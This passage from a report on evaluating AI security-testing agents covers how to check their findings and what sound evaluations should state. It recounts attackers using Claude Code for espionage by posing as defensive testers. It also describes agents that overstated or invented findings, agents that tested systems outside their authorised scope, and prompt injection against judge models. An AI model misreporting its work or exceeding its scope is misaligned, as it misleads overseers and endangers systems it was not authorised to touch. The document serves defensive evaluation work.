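Neither test involved a real attacker, but *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers had posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, a claim that a model cannot reliably check from the conversation alone.

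According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining logins that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is evidence that skilled attackers have used agents against real organisations. It does not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic can detect misuse only on its own service and may miss some there. Anthropic also published no technical indicators that outsiders could use to look for the same intrusions, so the 80% to 90% estimate rests on the company's own analysis.

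The AISI results suggest that false claims are now less of an obstacle, at least when the model can check its own success. For example, it can check whether it has administrator access by trying to use it. Many findings in an ordinary penetration test have no such clear check, so someone has to design one.

### Checking one finding

In one of its false findings, ARTEMIS tried default passwords, received status 200 and reported a successful login. The server had rejected the passwords and redirected the agent to the login page, which loaded normally. Repeating the request would have produced the same status, so reproducing a result isn't enough to confirm it.

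Suppose an agent testing the online shop reports that test account A can read an order placed by test account B. The check has four steps:

1. **Reproduce the result from the saved request.** Code sends the stored request again in a new session for account A. If the tester instead wrote a new request from the agent's description, it might differ from the one the agent sent. If the request changes data, the tester should repeat it only on a copy of the site.
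2. **Use a control that should fail.** The tester changes one thing that should make the server refuse, such as asking for an order that does not exist. If the reply looks the same, it is not evidence of a flaw.
3. **Confirm the effect independently.** Before the replay, the tester adds a random phrase to B's order and then searches A's reply for it. The owner can also check the server's log to see which account requested the order.
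4. **Have a person judge the impact.** Someone who knows the business decides whether the access is a mistake, what data it exposes and how urgently the owner should fix it.

The table shows the requests for the first two steps. The second is a control that should succeed if the test works.

| Request | Reply if the finding is true | What a different reply could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for B's order | The order, with the random phrase | The agent misread the first reply, or the owner has fixed the flaw |
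| B asks for B's order | The same order | The test is broken, perhaps because the order no longer exists |
| A asks for an order that does not exist | An error | The server sends the same page whatever the request |
| A logged-out visitor asks for B's order | A refusal or a login page | Anyone can read the order, which is a more serious flaw |

A control can therefore change a finding without disproving it. If the logged-out visitor also receives the order, the agent has found a real flaw but described it wrongly.

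Findings need human judgement even when all the technical checks pass. The shop might deliberately let members of one household see each other's orders, and the server's reply would not show that. A reviewer should also ask what the agent overlooked. ARTEMIS reported minor configuration faults on the machine with the graphical interface and moved on, missing the serious flaw that most of the professionals found there.

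### How much a positive check proves

Most checks sometimes report a flaw that isn't there. A positive result is more likely to be correct when the check is better and when real flaws are more common among the cases it examines.

Let η be the probability that a check is positive when the flaw is real, and φ the probability that it is positive when there is no flaw. A positive result multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by the likelihood ratio, Λ = η / φ.

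If 5% of suspected flaws are real, the odds that any one of them is real are 5 to 95, or about 0.0526. A positive result from a check with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 0.526, which is a probability of 0.526 / 1.526, or about 34%. A positive result from a second independent check with the same ratio raises the odds to 5.26 and the probability to about 84%.

The table shows this for 10,000 suspected flaws. Each check detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 9% of the other cases. The second check examines only the cases that passed the first.

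| Stage | Real flaws left | False alarms left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| After the first check | 450 | 855 | 34% |
| After a second, independent check | 405 | 77 | 84% |
| After a second check that copies the first half the time | 428 | 466 | 48% |

The second check rejects 778 false alarms but also 45 real flaws. A tester who needs to find every flaw should keep the rejected cases on a separate list instead of deleting them.

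The share of findings that are valid before a check matters as much as the check itself. In Lin and colleagues' study, 55% of the cheaper ARTEMIS version's findings were valid. If those findings went through one more independent check with a likelihood ratio of 10, about 92% of the ones that passed would be valid.

Noumi and colleagues derived the same formula after their testing tool overcounted successful attempts to make an AI model break its safety rules. Most of the replies it counted as successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that simple pattern-matching checks have a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If 5% of attempts succeed, a positive result from such a check is correct about 14% of the time.

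### Why a similar second model may add little

The rise from 34% to 84% assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. Two models from the same family, or one model with two prompts, often make the same mistake on the same input. In the last row of the table, the second check repeats the first check's verdict half the time and is independent otherwise. This lowers the second check's likelihood ratio from 10 to about 1.7, so 48% of the remaining findings are real instead of 84%.

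ARTEMIS's mistaken report of a successful login shows how this could happen. A second model given only the request and the status 200 might also report that the password worked. A request with a deliberately wrong password would expose the mistake, because it would also return status 200.

Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second check use a different model provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that the first model cannot influence. A different kind of evidence is probably safer than a different provider, because the same page can mislead models from two companies. But two programs can also share a fault, for example if both rely on the status code.

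A model that judges findings is also exposed to prompt injection through the server's reply. Using ordinary code to check a control request avoids this, because the code does not follow instructions in the reply.

### Tests that could not be evaluated

Some tests end without a usable answer. The login may expire, the server may stop responding, or the model's provider may block the request. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record such cases as failed attacks, which makes the target look safer than it is.

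The unanswered cases may also include an unusually high share of real flaws. In tests of AI models, a provider is more likely to block a reply when the attack is working. Similarly, an input that crashes a website's server may expose a serious flaw but produce no reply for the agent to read.

Suppose the first check from the table cannot evaluate 40% of the real flaws and 10% of the other cases. Among the same 10,000 suspected flaws, the results would be:

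| Recorded result | Cases | Real flaws among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,040 | 270 | 26% |
| Negative | 7,810 | 30 | 0.4% |
| Could not be evaluated | 1,150 | 200 | 17% |

If the tool counted the unanswered cases in the last row as negative, 230 real flaws would be hidden in a list of 8,960 apparently safe cases. When listed separately, the unanswered cases are the best place to look next, because about one in six contains a real flaw. The percentages are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real flaws are harder to evaluate than harmless cases.

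A report therefore needs at least three possible results: "confirmed", "not vulnerable in this test" and "could not be evaluated". Noumi and colleagues also use "could not be evaluated" when the budget for a second check runs out, or when the judging model changes its answer after someone rewords the question. The report should give the reason for each unevaluated case, since an expired login is easy to fix but testing a fragile server may require the owner's help.

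### What testers report and what researchers measure

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with a median of three years' experience in penetration testing. Of these, 85% said people should remain involved even if AI could do the whole job. Testers have an interest in keeping their jobs, which may have influenced their answers. The figure also may not represent the profession, because the researchers recruited respondents through public security communities and personal contacts.

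The same paper gives more direct evidence from an experiment with 40 participants. Yu and colleagues paired people with similar experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone spent eight hours testing an identical practice network. Participants with the agent produced more valid findings and covered more machines, although someone working without it had the highest individual score.

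The participants with the agent also tested out-of-scope systems much more often. Human supervision did not keep the work within the authorised limits, which is a good reason to use a mediator even when a professional oversees every session.

The same agent failed to gain access to any internal machine when it worked alone. That result applies to one inexpensive model, whereas the Astra models succeeded on a different network. Participants who used the same model also tended to follow similar attack paths. A client who hires two testers for broader coverage may therefore get less of it if both rely on the same agent.

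Yu and colleagues checked every claimed finding against the record of what happened and merged duplicates. For example, a participant who used the same database access to export more data did not get credit for a second finding. Without this rule, an agent could raise its score by describing one flaw in several ways.

Researchers often measure less than this. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published from January 2023 to March 2026 in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They also warn that final task success does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully, stayed within scope or respected its permissions. The review does not cover the newest systems, but the same gaps would make any new result hard to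 interpret.

### What a sound evaluation must state

An evaluation of a security agent should give readers at least the following information:

- The exact model, orchestrator and tools, since the choice of orchestrator strongly affected the results in the HexStrike-AI study.
- The safeguards in force, the agent's starting access and any errors in the setup that helped it.
- The target's defences, and whether anyone was watching and free to stop the attack.
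- The number of runs that started, finished and succeeded, with their limits on time and tokens. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured ability.
- The definition of success and the safeguards against cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber evaluations. Details of the definition matter, as when SCRIPTIOC-BENCH scores fell once the full web address had to match.
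- The number of confirmed findings, false findings and tests without an answer, and who or what checked them.
- Every attempt to act outside the scope, including those that a mediator blocked.
- The full cost, including the people who supervised the agent and checked its work.

The cost of checking findings can change which agent looks cheaper. Over ten hours, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $30 in model fees for each valid finding, compared with $66 for the better version. If a professional paid $60 an hour needs one hour to check each of the 11 findings that each version submitted, the cost per valid finding rises to about $140 for both.
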